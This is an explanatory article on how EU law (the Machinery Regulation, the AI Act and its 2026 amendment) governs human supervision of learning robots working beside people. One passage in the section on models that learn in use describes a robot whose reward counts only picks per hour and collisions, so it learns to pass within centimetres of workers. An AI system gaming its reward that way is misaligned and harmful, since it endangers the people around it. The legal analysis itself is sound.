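# Human supervision of learning machines that work alongside people in the European Union

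## What are learning machines that work alongside people, and which EU laws cover them?

A learning machine is a machine whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. A training program adjusts the control software until the machine's actions fit a set of examples or score well on a task, so engineers do not write out every rule the machine follows. Training may stop before the machine goes on sale or continue while it works. An arm that grips loose parts out of a box can be a learning machine, and so can a wheeled robot that finds its own way through a hospital. Many robots now work in the same rooms as people. Where they act on their own, EU law generally calls for human supervision, meaning that a person watches the machine and can correct or stop it.

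Most of these robots are legally machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers any assembly of linked parts with a drive system, at least one moving part and a specific application. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the regulation does not rely on the word "robot" but concludes that robots regularly meet its definition. Some robots fall under its exclusions, which include seagoing vessels, many vehicles and most household appliances.

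A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot designed to share a workspace with people without a fixed fence between them. According to Eurofound (2024), the EU agency that studies working conditions, AI has made closer contact between workers and robots possible in such spaces. Safety depends on more than the robot itself. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, describes the cobot as one part of a "collaborative application", the entire system in which people and robots interact. For example, an arm that moves slowly and stops on contact can be safe with a soft gripper but dangerous with a blade.

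### The machines in European workplaces

Eight Universal Robots cobots help form glass at the German manufacturer Hofmann Glastechnik, according to a photo caption in *Press Releases* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that compiles the industry's statistics. Siemens has tested a robot on logistics tasks in its Erlangen factory, and BMW uses a humanoid robot in making cars and batteries, according to Diena.lt's Lithuanian news report *Pramonėje daugėja robotų*. Carmakers testing humanoids usually run fewer than ten, according to DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian summary of IFR's annual count. Customers worldwide bought about 7,000 humanoids in 2025, many of them to generate training data for AI models rather than to do a job.

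Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. The EU had 712,000 in operation in 2025, up from 390,000 in 2015, according to DC News. New installations in the EU fell 11% in 2025, to 60,500, while installations worldwide rose 11%, to more than 600,000. Germany accounted for 41% of the EU installations, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Customers worldwide bought more than 64,500 cobots in 2024, nearly 12% of all new industrial robots, according to IFR figures in Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*.

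IFR counts most warehouse robots in a separate series for service robots. Suppliers reported selling 117,500 transport and logistics robots worldwide in 2025, up 21%, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). IFR sampled 238 suppliers and did not scale the figure up to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher. It also draws a different sample each year, so the growth rate is weak evidence of a trend.

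The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) surveys workers instead of suppliers. Its *Use of digital technologies in the workplace* (2025) draws on interviews with 25,688 people in the EU in spring 2025. The agency groups countries by the share of workers who use at least one "advanced" technology, but that category includes wearable devices such as smart glasses, so the shares don't show how many people work beside robots. The sales counts also don't separate robots that run on trained models from robots that follow a fixed program, so the number of learning machines working in the EU remains unknown.

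### Frozen, updated, or learning in use

The part of the machine that learns is its control model, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The model turns sensor readings *s* into a movement *a*, written *a* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where θ stands for the parameters. Training searches for values of θ that produce good movements. The main question for supervision is when θ can still change.

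In a frozen model, the parameters θ keep the values they had on the day of sale, so the machine's response to a given situation stays constant. Nobody may know that response in advance if the situation was absent from the training data, such as a warehouse picker on a stepladder in a reflective rain cape. The machine's behaviour can also change while θ stays the same. For example, a mobile robot that redraws its map after someone moves a rack will take a new route.

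In a periodically updated model, θ changes in steps. The developer collects operating data from machines in the field (failed grips, emergency stops, blocked aisles), retrains the model on its own computers, tests the new version and releases it as a software update. Every robot on version 8 runs the same parameters, and anyone can compare versions 8 and 9 on the same test to see what changed.

If a model learns in use, its parameters θ change while the machine works. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which Mahler describes as a robot trying different actions and learning from the outcomes. After each action, the software computes a score and adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. Mahler's example is a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles as it meets more of them. However, a higher score doesn't mean safer behaviour if the score is badly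 designed. If it rewards items picked per hour and penalises nothing short of a collision, the robot can learn to pass within a few centimetres of people.

Some systems are hard to classify. A system that retrains itself every night and installs the result without human review has version numbers, like an updated model, but for the person on the warehouse floor it is close to a system that learns in use.

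These differences matter because a supervisor's skill is largely knowing what a robot tends to do. Experience gained from months of watching a frozen model stays valid. A new release can make part of that experience obsolete, but on a known date, so the employer can brief its staff. When the model learns in use, the experience goes out of date gradually and without notice. Test results from before the sale age in the same way. IFR, which has no commercial interest in exaggerating the problem, wrote in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* that autonomy based on AI makes testing, validation and human oversight "more complex—but also more necessary". The Machinery Regulation calls learning in use "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term.

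### A warehouse and the people in it

An invented warehouse illustrates the legal questions. Mobile picking robots, each a wheeled base with an arm, take items from the shelves and put them into crates. Human pickers work in the same aisles. A control model determines each robot's route, speed and grip, and the model's developer updates it using operating data that the robots send back. One employee supervises several robots from a screen. Shortly after an update, a robot rounds the end of an aisle faster than it used to and knocks a picker down while the supervisor is dealing with a jammed gripper on another robot.

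The manufacturer, which makes the robot and sells it under its own name, has most of the duties in the Machinery Regulation. Under the Regulation, a company that builds machines and puts them into service for its own use is also a manufacturer. For example, an online retailer that develops its own picking robots is a manufacturer even if it never sells one.

The model supplier trains the control model and licenses it to the manufacturer. If the supplier also sells separate software that performs a safety function, such as detecting people in the robot's path, that software can be a safety component, a product with its own legal requirements. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market is the provider. The provider may be the model supplier or the manufacturer, depending on how they arrange the sale.

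The integrator installs the robots, connects them to the warehouse software and sets the speed limits for each zone. Under the regulation, a robot arm that cannot yet perform any specific application is "partly completed machinery". An integrator that gives it a gripper and a task may turn it into a machine, and can then take on the manufacturer's duties for that machine. The same can happen when an integrator links robots, conveyors and a control system so that they work as a single whole.

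The employer runs the warehouse and is the "deployer" under the AI Act, meaning that it uses an AI system in its work. It employs the supervisor, whose job is to watch the robots and intervene. The injured picker may also be its employee, or may come from a temporary work agency, which adds another company to the dispute.

After an update, a robot may no longer be the machine that the manufacturer assessed. Article 3 of the Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities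 for it. The definition excludes updates that the manufacturer planned from the start, but it may include retraining that an employer does on its own initiative to make the robots faster.

### Regulations, directives and the CE mark

A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every Member State. A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each state writes or amends its own law to reach that result. If the robot was sold under the Machinery Regulation, the injured picker's lawyer can cite the regulation itself on the robot's design. The employer's duties rest on a directive, so the lawyer cites the French Labour Code if the warehouse is in Lyon and the German Occupational Safety and Health Act if it is in Leipzig. A worker normally cannot sue a private employer on the text of a directive alone.

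The CE mark is the manufacturer's own indication that a product meets the EU requirements that apply to it, and no authority awards it. Before affixing the mark, the manufacturer of the picking robot must first assess the machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and then design the robot to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation. These requirements set goals but leave the technical means open, an approach that Mahler traces to the EU's "New Approach" to product law. The technical detail is in harmonised standards, which are European standards. Once the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal, products that follow them are presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. A manufacturer may ignore the standards, but it must then show by other means that its design is safe enough.

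The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the machine meets the requirements. For most machinery, the manufacturer does this itself. Annex I lists categories with a serious inherent risk. For those in Part A, the assessment must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation with official authorisation. For those in Part B, the manufacturer can still do the assessment alone if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Under Article 6, such a category belongs in Part A if, among other possible reasons, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology remain uncertain. Both reasons fit machine learning well, and Part A includes certain safety functions that rely on it.

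Finally, the manufacturer compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the mark on the robot. After that, no Member State may keep the robot off its market for reasons the regulation covers. National market surveillance authorities can still inspect it and order its withdrawal or recall if it proves dangerous.

The rules above cover the machine as its maker delivers it. A separate body of law governs its use, because the manufacturer and the employer know and control different things. The manufacturer knows the design and can remove a hazard once for every buyer, but it does not know how wide the aisles are in Leipzig, how many temporary workers arrive before Christmas, or how many robots one person has to watch. The employer knows these things but cannot redesign the robot.

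The split between product rules and workplace rules also follows the EU's own powers. Product rules serve the single market, so they are uniform, and a state may not require a safer design. Rules on working conditions set a minimum that states may exceed. Under Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation, Member States may protect workers who install or use machines, as long as their rules do not permit changes to the machine that are incompatible with the regulation. For example, a government could require ten hours of training for robot supervisors, but it could not make an extra sensor a condition of selling the robot.

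Learning machines make this division harder to maintain. The seller keeps changing the robot after the sale through updates, which use data from the employer's workplace. An employer that changes its shift pattern also changes the data that the next version of the model learns from.

### The laws and their dates

In the table, a duty-holder is the person or company that must comply, or that has to pay under a liability rule.

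| Law | What it governs | Main duty-holders | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Safe design and construction of machinery | Manufacturers | Until 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | The same, with new rules on software and self-evolving behaviour | Manufacturers, importers, distributors, and whoever substantially modifies a machine | From 20 January 2027 |
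| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | AI systems, according to their level of risk | Providers and deployers | High-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as managing workers; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Framework Directive 89/391/EEC | Health and safety at work | Employers, with some duties for workers | In national law since the end of 1992 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), (EU) 2016/679 | Personal data | Whoever decides why and how to process the data, and companies that process it for them | Since 25 May 2018 |
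| Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 | Work that a digital platform organises, including automated monitoring and decisions | Digital labour platforms | Deadline for national law: 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

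In early December 2026 the old Machinery Directive therefore still governs new robots. The rules change on 20 January 2027, but machines already on the market under the old rules by then may still be sold or passed on. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a consultancy's guide, lists the dates and shows that some of them moved by six days in 2023 because the legislator had miscalculated them.

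The AI Act affects both the robots in a warehouse and the software that manages its workers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, and its high-risk examples include AI safety components of products and AI tools for managing workers. Software that assigns orders to human pickers and ranks their speed could therefore be high-risk from 2 December 2027, whether or not the robot is. For AI inside the robot, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 places the corresponding requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

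The GDPR applies as soon as the robots' cameras record identifiable pickers, and it continues to apply when the model supplier retrains its model on the footage. The Platform Work Directive applies only if a digital labour platform organises the work, such as an app that assigns picking shifts to freelancers. It does not cover a warehouse with ordinary employees, even if software gives them their orders. Which Product Liability Directive applies depends on when the robot reached the market or entered service. The 1985 directive still covers a robot already at work in November 2026, while the new one covers an identical robot that comes onto the market in January 2027.

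## When does the law treat a machine as one that learns?

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation each describe software that can learn, but they do not cover the same machines. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes this capacity optional, so a vision model whose parameters never change after the sale is still an AI system. An expert system that reasons from facts and rules encoded by its engineers, with no training, can be one too.

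The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses a narrower expression, "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It appears in two entries in Annex I, Part A, which apply from 20 January 2027. Item 5 covers safety components, which in this regulation are parts sold separately. Item 6 covers systems built into a machine, and for these the notified body examines only the learning system, not the whole robot. A safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk, such as stopping an arm when a hand comes near, and its failure could increase that risk.

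For both items the manufacturer must involve a notified body in one of three ways. The body can examine a specimen of the design, and the manufacturer then checks its own production against that specimen. The body can also approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each machine individually.

The word "self-evolving" is undefined and can be read in two ways. The broad reading covers any safety function that a machine acquired through training, even if the model has been frozen since. The narrow reading covers only safety functions that keep changing in use. A person detector that adjusts its own parameters on the warehouse floor is covered under both readings. A frozen detector, which is simpler to test and supervise, is covered only under the broad one.

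### Does a frozen model evolve?

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. It is hard to say that a frozen detector's behaviour evolves, let alone by itself. The phrase also includes "machine learning approaches" separately, so the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing if every trained safety function counted.

Annex III supports the same reading because its general principles cover evolution after sale, which a frozen model does not undergo. They require the manufacturer to assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and could arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour.

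Other lists give weaker support. Annex II, the regulation's list of example safety components, has separate entries for software that ensures safety functions and for components with self-evolving behaviour. Some safety software must therefore fall outside the self-evolving class, but that could be software that engineers wrote by hand. In July 2026 the EU also added a set of technology codes to the AI Act, which authorities use to record what each notified body is competent to assess. They include separate codes for systems that process images and systems that "learn from their environment". EU lawmakers can evidently single out learning in use when they want to, although they did so here in a different law, three years later.

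The broad reading relies mainly on the rule's purpose. Recital 54 of the Machinery Regulation, as Mahler reports it, justifies the stricter treatment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, which could make harm more likely and more severe. A frozen detector has at least two of these features. It depends on the images it was trained on, and its maker cannot tell from its millions of parameters why it misses a person in a reflective cape. Change after the sale is not among the four features. Article 6's reasons for putting a category in Part A, a lack of standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, also apply to frozen models.

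There is also an argument for the broad reading based on the word "self-evolving". A trained model's behaviour develops as the training program adjusts the parameters, without anyone writing it, so the word might describe training rather than changes in the machine after it is sold. That use of the word is strained but possible.

The drafting history does not settle the matter. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems that ensure safety functions, but Parliament and Council replaced that term. They may have meant to shorten the list, and may also have wanted to avoid the term "AI" while its definition in the AI Act was still being negotiated. Mahler suspects that the new wording was meant to capture AI without a fixed definition. His own usage is mixed. He treats "self-evolving" as equivalent to "self-learning" and worries about behaviour that a robot learns after its initial risk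 assessment, which fits the narrow reading. Yet his example of a system that needs third-party assessment is an emergency stop device that uses machine learning, and he does not specify whether it goes on learning.

The narrow reading is easy to apply because it depends only on whether the parameters can change without a new release. It also gives manufacturers a reason to freeze their models. However, a manufacturer that ships a retrained detector every Monday could then avoid the notified body, even though the pickers meet a new detector every week. A frozen detector can also have a gap in its training data that the manufacturer never noticed but an outside examiner might have found, and every robot with that version has the same gap. The system that retrains itself every night and installs the result without human review probably counts as self-evolving on either reading, since no person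 decides on the change.

The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, although the broad reading fits its purpose better. No court can have applied the category yet. Until the Commission or the Court of Justice clarifies it, a manufacturer that assesses a frozen safety function without a notified body risks a market surveillance authority reading the phrase broadly and concluding that the robot went through the wrong procedure.

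### How the reading affects high-risk status

The answer also determines whether the AI Act's strictest product requirements can apply to the robot. Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the AI system is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The high-risk requirements for AI in machinery will now come through the Machinery Regulation, but Article 6(1) still determines which systems they cover.

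The two readings give different results for a mobile robot with a built-in frozen person detector. Mobile robots as such are not on the Annex I list. On the broad reading, item 6 requires a notified body to assess the detector, which also satisfies the third-party condition, so the detector is high-risk. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer assesses the detector alone, so the third-party condition is not met and the detector is not high-risk. The ordinary requirements of the Machinery Regulation still apply, and the manufacturer must assess the risk that the robot fails to detect someone.

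The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not discuss the expression "self-evolving", but they limit the effect of the narrow reading by counting products in Part B of Annex I as well as those in Part A. Part B manufacturers may follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, but the Commission argues that obligatory standards are a form of enhanced scrutiny, and that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine the risk class of its AI.

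One objection to the Commission's position is that Article 6(1) refers to products that must undergo third-party assessment, and a Part B manufacturer that follows the standards need not undergo one. The Commission relies on a recital in the EU's toy safety rules that supports its position for toys. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, also assumes that a product can contain high-risk AI while its manufacturer assesses it without a notified body. That makes the Commission's position more plausible, although the relevant passages concern other kinds of products and no longer machinery.

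Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" and logic units that ensure safety functions. The entry for protective devices clearly covers a detector sold separately. It is less likely to cover one that a manufacturer builds into its own robot, because Part B, unlike item 6 of Part A, does not expressly mention built-in systems. The table shows the results for a person detector in a robot that is not itself on the list.

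| Person detector | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns in use | Notified body; high-risk | Notified body; high-risk |
| Frozen, built into the robot | Notified body; high-risk | Manufacturer assesses alone; not high-risk |
| Frozen, sold separately | Notified body; high-risk | Manufacturer may assess alone if it follows harmonised standards; high-risk in the Commission's view |

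The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The text is not binding, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), who apply the draft to machines and robots for the law firm Taylor Wessing, add that it creates no new obligations. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software vendor, expected the final version by the end of the year. None appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the Commission's page for the guidelines still offers the May draft. Because the draft predates the July amendment, the Commission will have to revise it.

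### Four functions under the 2026 definition

The July amendment also changed what counts as a safety component in the AI Act. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The new wording specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, but has less control over whether a component qualifies through the danger of its failure, because that depends on how the machine works.

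Two new paragraphs in Article 6 refine the test. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b brings back those whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety", but does not mention property. A system that only speeds up the work and can at worst damage goods therefore seems to be excluded, although Article 3(14) alone would include it.

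An example in the European Commission's draft still applies under the new text. An AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is energy efficiency. According to the Commission, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and malfunctions include missed detections, late responses and a gradual drift in performance.

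Obstacle detection is a safety component if it exists to protect people. The draft's example is a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a lower speed. The answer can differ if a separate laser scanner stops the robot for people and the trained model only steers it around misplaced crates. The model's purpose is then automation, and the scanner still stops the robot if the model fails. The manufacturer cannot get this result by wording alone. The Commission considers a disclaimer insufficient if the rest of the provider's material promotes the use it excludes, so a brochure that praises the model for keeping pickers safe would count against the manufacturer.

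Route optimisation normally falls under the exclusion in paragraph 1a, because a poor order of aisles just makes the crates arrive late. However, some warehouses keep robots and people apart by routing alone, for example by closing an aisle to robots while pickers restock it. A planner that sends a robot into the closed aisle endangers the pickers, so paragraph 1b applies. In the invented warehouse of the previous section, one model determines route, speed and grip. Its provider could hardly claim that the model serves solely non-safety purposes, since a robot's speed at the end of an aisle determines how hard it hits someone.

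A grasping model automates picking by deciding where and how firmly the gripper holds an item. If it drops a 12-kilogram box above an aisle where people walk, it endangers them, so the model is a safety component under paragraph 1b. It will still rarely be high-risk. The picking robot is not on the Annex I list, and Part A covers only systems that ensure a safety function within the meaning of the Machinery Regulation, which means a protective measure. A grasping model does not serve as a protective measure, even if its failure can injure people, so the third-party condition is not met under either reading of "self-evolving". For machines outside Annex I, paragraph 1b adds little in practice.

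Emergency braking on a forklift is the clearest safety component of the four. A driver steers the truck, and a trained camera system brakes it when someone steps behind it. Whether the system is high-risk depends on the truck and on whether the system is sold separately. An ordinary forklift is not on the list, so a frozen braking system that comes with the truck is high-risk only on the broad reading. A truck that lifts its driver more than three metres, with a risk of falling, is in Part B, so in the Commission's view the same braking software in that truck would be high-risk even if it never learns again. A retrofit kit that detects people is also in Part B, as a separate protective device.

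These classifications don't follow the degree of danger very closely. A grasping model that drops heavy boxes is not classed as high-risk, while a braking system that reduces accidents can be. This is partly deliberate, because people rely on protective systems. They take less care near a truck that they expect to stop, so a failure is especially dangerous.

### When later learning is a substantial modification

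A robot that passed its assessment may behave differently a year later. Under the Machinery Regulation, whether it is still the same machine depends first on whether the manufacturer planned the change. Suppose a picking robot is allowed to adjust its approach speed between 0.3 and 1 metre per second as it learns an aisle, while the settings of its person detector stay fixed. If the manufacturer assessed the whole range before the sale, a robot that settles on 0.9 metres per second still counts as the same machine. The regulation already requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour.

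Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after the sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider therefore has to describe what may change and how the system will remain compliant, not just state that it will learn. In practice, this means setting limits, testing each new state of the model, and having a way to return to an earlier one.

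The two laws set different thresholds for unplanned changes. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that increases risk is substantial only if it also requires certain new protective measures, such as guards. If unplanned retraining makes a detector miss one person in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand, that probably affects compliance with the AI Act's accuracy requirement. It may not be a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, because reinstalling the old version could fix the problem without a new guard.

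For robots, the Machinery Regulation's threshold applies, because Article 43 of the AI Act no longer applies to AI in machinery. The articles that the Commission must carry over include the one on technical documentation, which covers the description of planned changes, but not Article 43. Article 43 still applies directly to other high-risk AI in the warehouse, such as software that assigns orders and learns from the pickers' speed.

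It also matters who made the change. An employer that retrains its robots without the manufacturer's agreement may well take on the manufacturer's obligations under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation. If a robot drifts beyond the planned limits by itself, no person has modified it. The better view is that its limits were never adequate, which makes the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall a machine that it has reason to believe does not comply.

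Many cases will lie between these two. Mahler points out that the user, not the manufacturer, often sets a robot's tasks and the area in which it moves, and that both change frequently. If an employer extends the robots' area to a loading bay, the manufacturer may or may not have planned for this, and the instructions for use are the first place to check. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers under Article 17 as soon as they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

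A modification can also move a robot into Part A. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot with a frozen person detector and relies on the narrow reading to assess it without a notified body. The employer's technicians later switch on a function that lets the detector learn from the warehouse cameras, which makes it self-evolving on any reading. If this change is a substantial modification, the employer must follow the Part A procedure and bring in a notified body before putting the robot back to work.

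## Does the AI Act still apply to AI inside machinery?

Very little of it does. A robot's AI can still be high-risk under the AI Act, but the July amendment means that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act still applies directly to other AI in the warehouse, such as software that ranks the pickers by speed.

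### From Section A to Section B

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation each have an Annex I and an Annex III, which are easy to confuse. In the AI Act, Annex I lists the EU product laws whose products can contain high-risk AI, and Annex III lists uses of AI that are high-risk in themselves, such as managing workers. In the Machinery Regulation, Annex I lists riskier machines and Annex III sets design requirements.

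The European Union's July amendment to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's full high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act relies on each sector's own legislation to take up the AI requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains.

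The practical effect of this move depends on Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which the amendment also rewrote. Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product. Article 6(1) sets the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 60a lets Member States allow tests in real conditions. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other EU laws, but also contain transitional rules and the Commission's duty to review the Act. Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (test environments under an authority's supervision), apply only once the product law has integrated the high-risk requirements.

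Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts the high-risk AI it covers from the Act's general rules, including its list of prohibited practices and the duty to support AI literacy among staff. On this reading, an employer must support the AI literacy of people who operate a grasping model that is not high-risk, but has no such duty for a high-risk person detector on the same robot. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted fewer general rules for the more dangerous system, and a court may read the provision more narrowly.

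New text in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation reintroduces the high-risk requirements. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements to Annex III of that regulation for AI systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. They have two months to object, and either can extend that by another two. To meet the deadline of 2 August 2028, the Commission has to notify them by early June 2028, or by early April if either extends the period.

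Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation now contains an interim rule for the period before machinery has its own AI standards. A high-risk AI system that complies with harmonised standards written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, presents this as an aid to manufacturers until the delegated acts arrive, but the wording makes that doubtful. Until those acts apply, Annex III has no requirements specifically for high-risk AI systems, so the presumption has almost nothing to apply to. Its rules on self-evolving behaviour come closest, but the amendment leaves open whether they count.

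The bridge also depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development. As Ahmadi and Haas point out, a manufacturer with no standard to follow must still assess its machine's risks against the current state of the art.

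### What the delegated acts must contain

The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect. The table also includes the main provisions missing from that list.

| AI Act provision | Subject | High-risk AI in machinery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) | Risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Delegated acts must reflect it |
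| Article 17 | The provider's quality management system | Delegated acts must reflect it |
| Article 19 | The provider's duty to keep the system's automatic logs | Delegated acts must reflect it |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after the sale | Delegated acts must reflect it |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents to the authorities | Delegated acts must reflect it |
| Article 25 | Duties along the supply chain, including those of model suppliers | Not on the list |
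| Article 26 | The deployer's duties, including the choice of supervisors | Not on the list |
| Article 43 | Conformity assessment | Not on the list; the Machinery Regulation's procedures apply |
| Article 99 | Fines | Not on the list; Member States set penalties for breaches of the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission has some freedom even with the provisions on the list. It must ensure that the "relevant requirements" are "reflected", but neither expression obliges it to copy them. It could adapt a requirement to machines, or leave one out because it considers the existing text of Annex III sufficient. Some of the requirements also fit poorly in Annex III, which sets out how a manufacturer must design and build a machine. Article 14 fits, because a robot can be built so that a person can oversee it. But quality management and incident reporting are activities of a company, so the Commission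 will have to express them as design requirements or widen the annex's scope.

The most important omission for supervision is Article 26, which requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission cannot add it, because its new power extends only to Annex III, which does not bind employers. From August 2028 a manufacturer will have to build a high-risk robot that a competent person can supervise, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation will require the warehouse to appoint that person. The employer's duties will come from workplace safety law, which is older and more general. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* is one of several commentaries that describe the protection as moved rather than dropped, which is fair for the manufacturer's duties but not for Article 26.

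For other products, Article 25 requires the company that supplies an AI model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The July amendment added fines for breaching this duty. The duty does not apply to the warehouse robot, so if the robot's detector starts to miss people after an update, the manufacturer's access to the supplier's training data depends on what it negotiated in the licence.

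The AI Act's requirements address risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, whereas the delegated acts add "health and safety requirements". The delegated acts can cover a detector that recognises wheelchair users less reliably, because that is a safety problem. It is less clear that they can cover a robot whose cameras record workers more than its task requires. The Commission must take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include fundamental rights, but it has to do so through safety requirements.

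### The warehouse robot, date by date

A picking robot is high-risk under both readings of "self-evolving" if its person detector keeps learning in use. If a warehouse buys the robot in December 2026, the old Machinery Directive applies and there are no AI-specific design rules. If the manufacturer places it on the market in spring 2027, the Machinery Regulation applies. A notified body must then assess the detector, and the manufacturer must have considered how its behaviour could evolve. From August 2028 the manufacturer must also meet the requirements in the delegated acts as part of the same assessment, and EUROGIP expects no separate assessment under the AI Act.

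The change therefore has little immediate effect. In Northern Ireland, where EU rules for goods still apply, the Department for the Economy (2026) told the regional assembly that the amendment affects how authorities and manufacturers will assess AI-enabled machinery and brings no immediate new obligations for all machinery. If the detector is frozen and the narrow reading is right, the change does not affect it, because the detector was never high-risk.

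The amendment does not settle whether a robot model that goes on sale in 2027 must meet the new requirements if it is still on sale after August 2028. Under the AI Act itself, a manufacturer may keep selling a type of AI system that was on the market before the deadline, as long as its design stays the same. EU product law, however, normally applies to each unit separately. Unless the delegated acts contain a similar exemption, a robot that leaves the factory in September 2028 must meet the new requirements, even if identical robots have been on sale for a year. Article 111 of the AI Act, which contains the exemption, still applies to machinery, but its wording only limits the application of that Act, so the Machinery Regulation could turn out stricter on this point.

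### Who wanted the change, and why

The Commission did not propose taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime. Its proposal, as the title shows, would have amended the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation but not the Machinery Regulation. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that Parliament wanted to take all the product sectors out of the direct regime and that the Commission was at first firmly opposed. The talks broke down in late April 2026. By her account, industry lobbying and the personal intervention of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then brought France and Italy closer to Germany's position. The deal of 7 May took out only machinery, one of the twelve sectors. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the machinery amendment as a late and contentious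 addition.

The Commission did not oppose every special arrangement for a sector. In December 2025 it had itself proposed to deal with the overlap between the AI Act and the rules on medical devices, as DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) notes. DIGITALEUROPE regrets that the deal left that sector out.

Machinery makers argued they faced two sets of rules for the same risk. VDMA, the German machinery association, called this "burdensome double regulation" and claimed the AI Act was delaying the use of AI in industry. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, welcomed the end of double conformity assessment and estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year.

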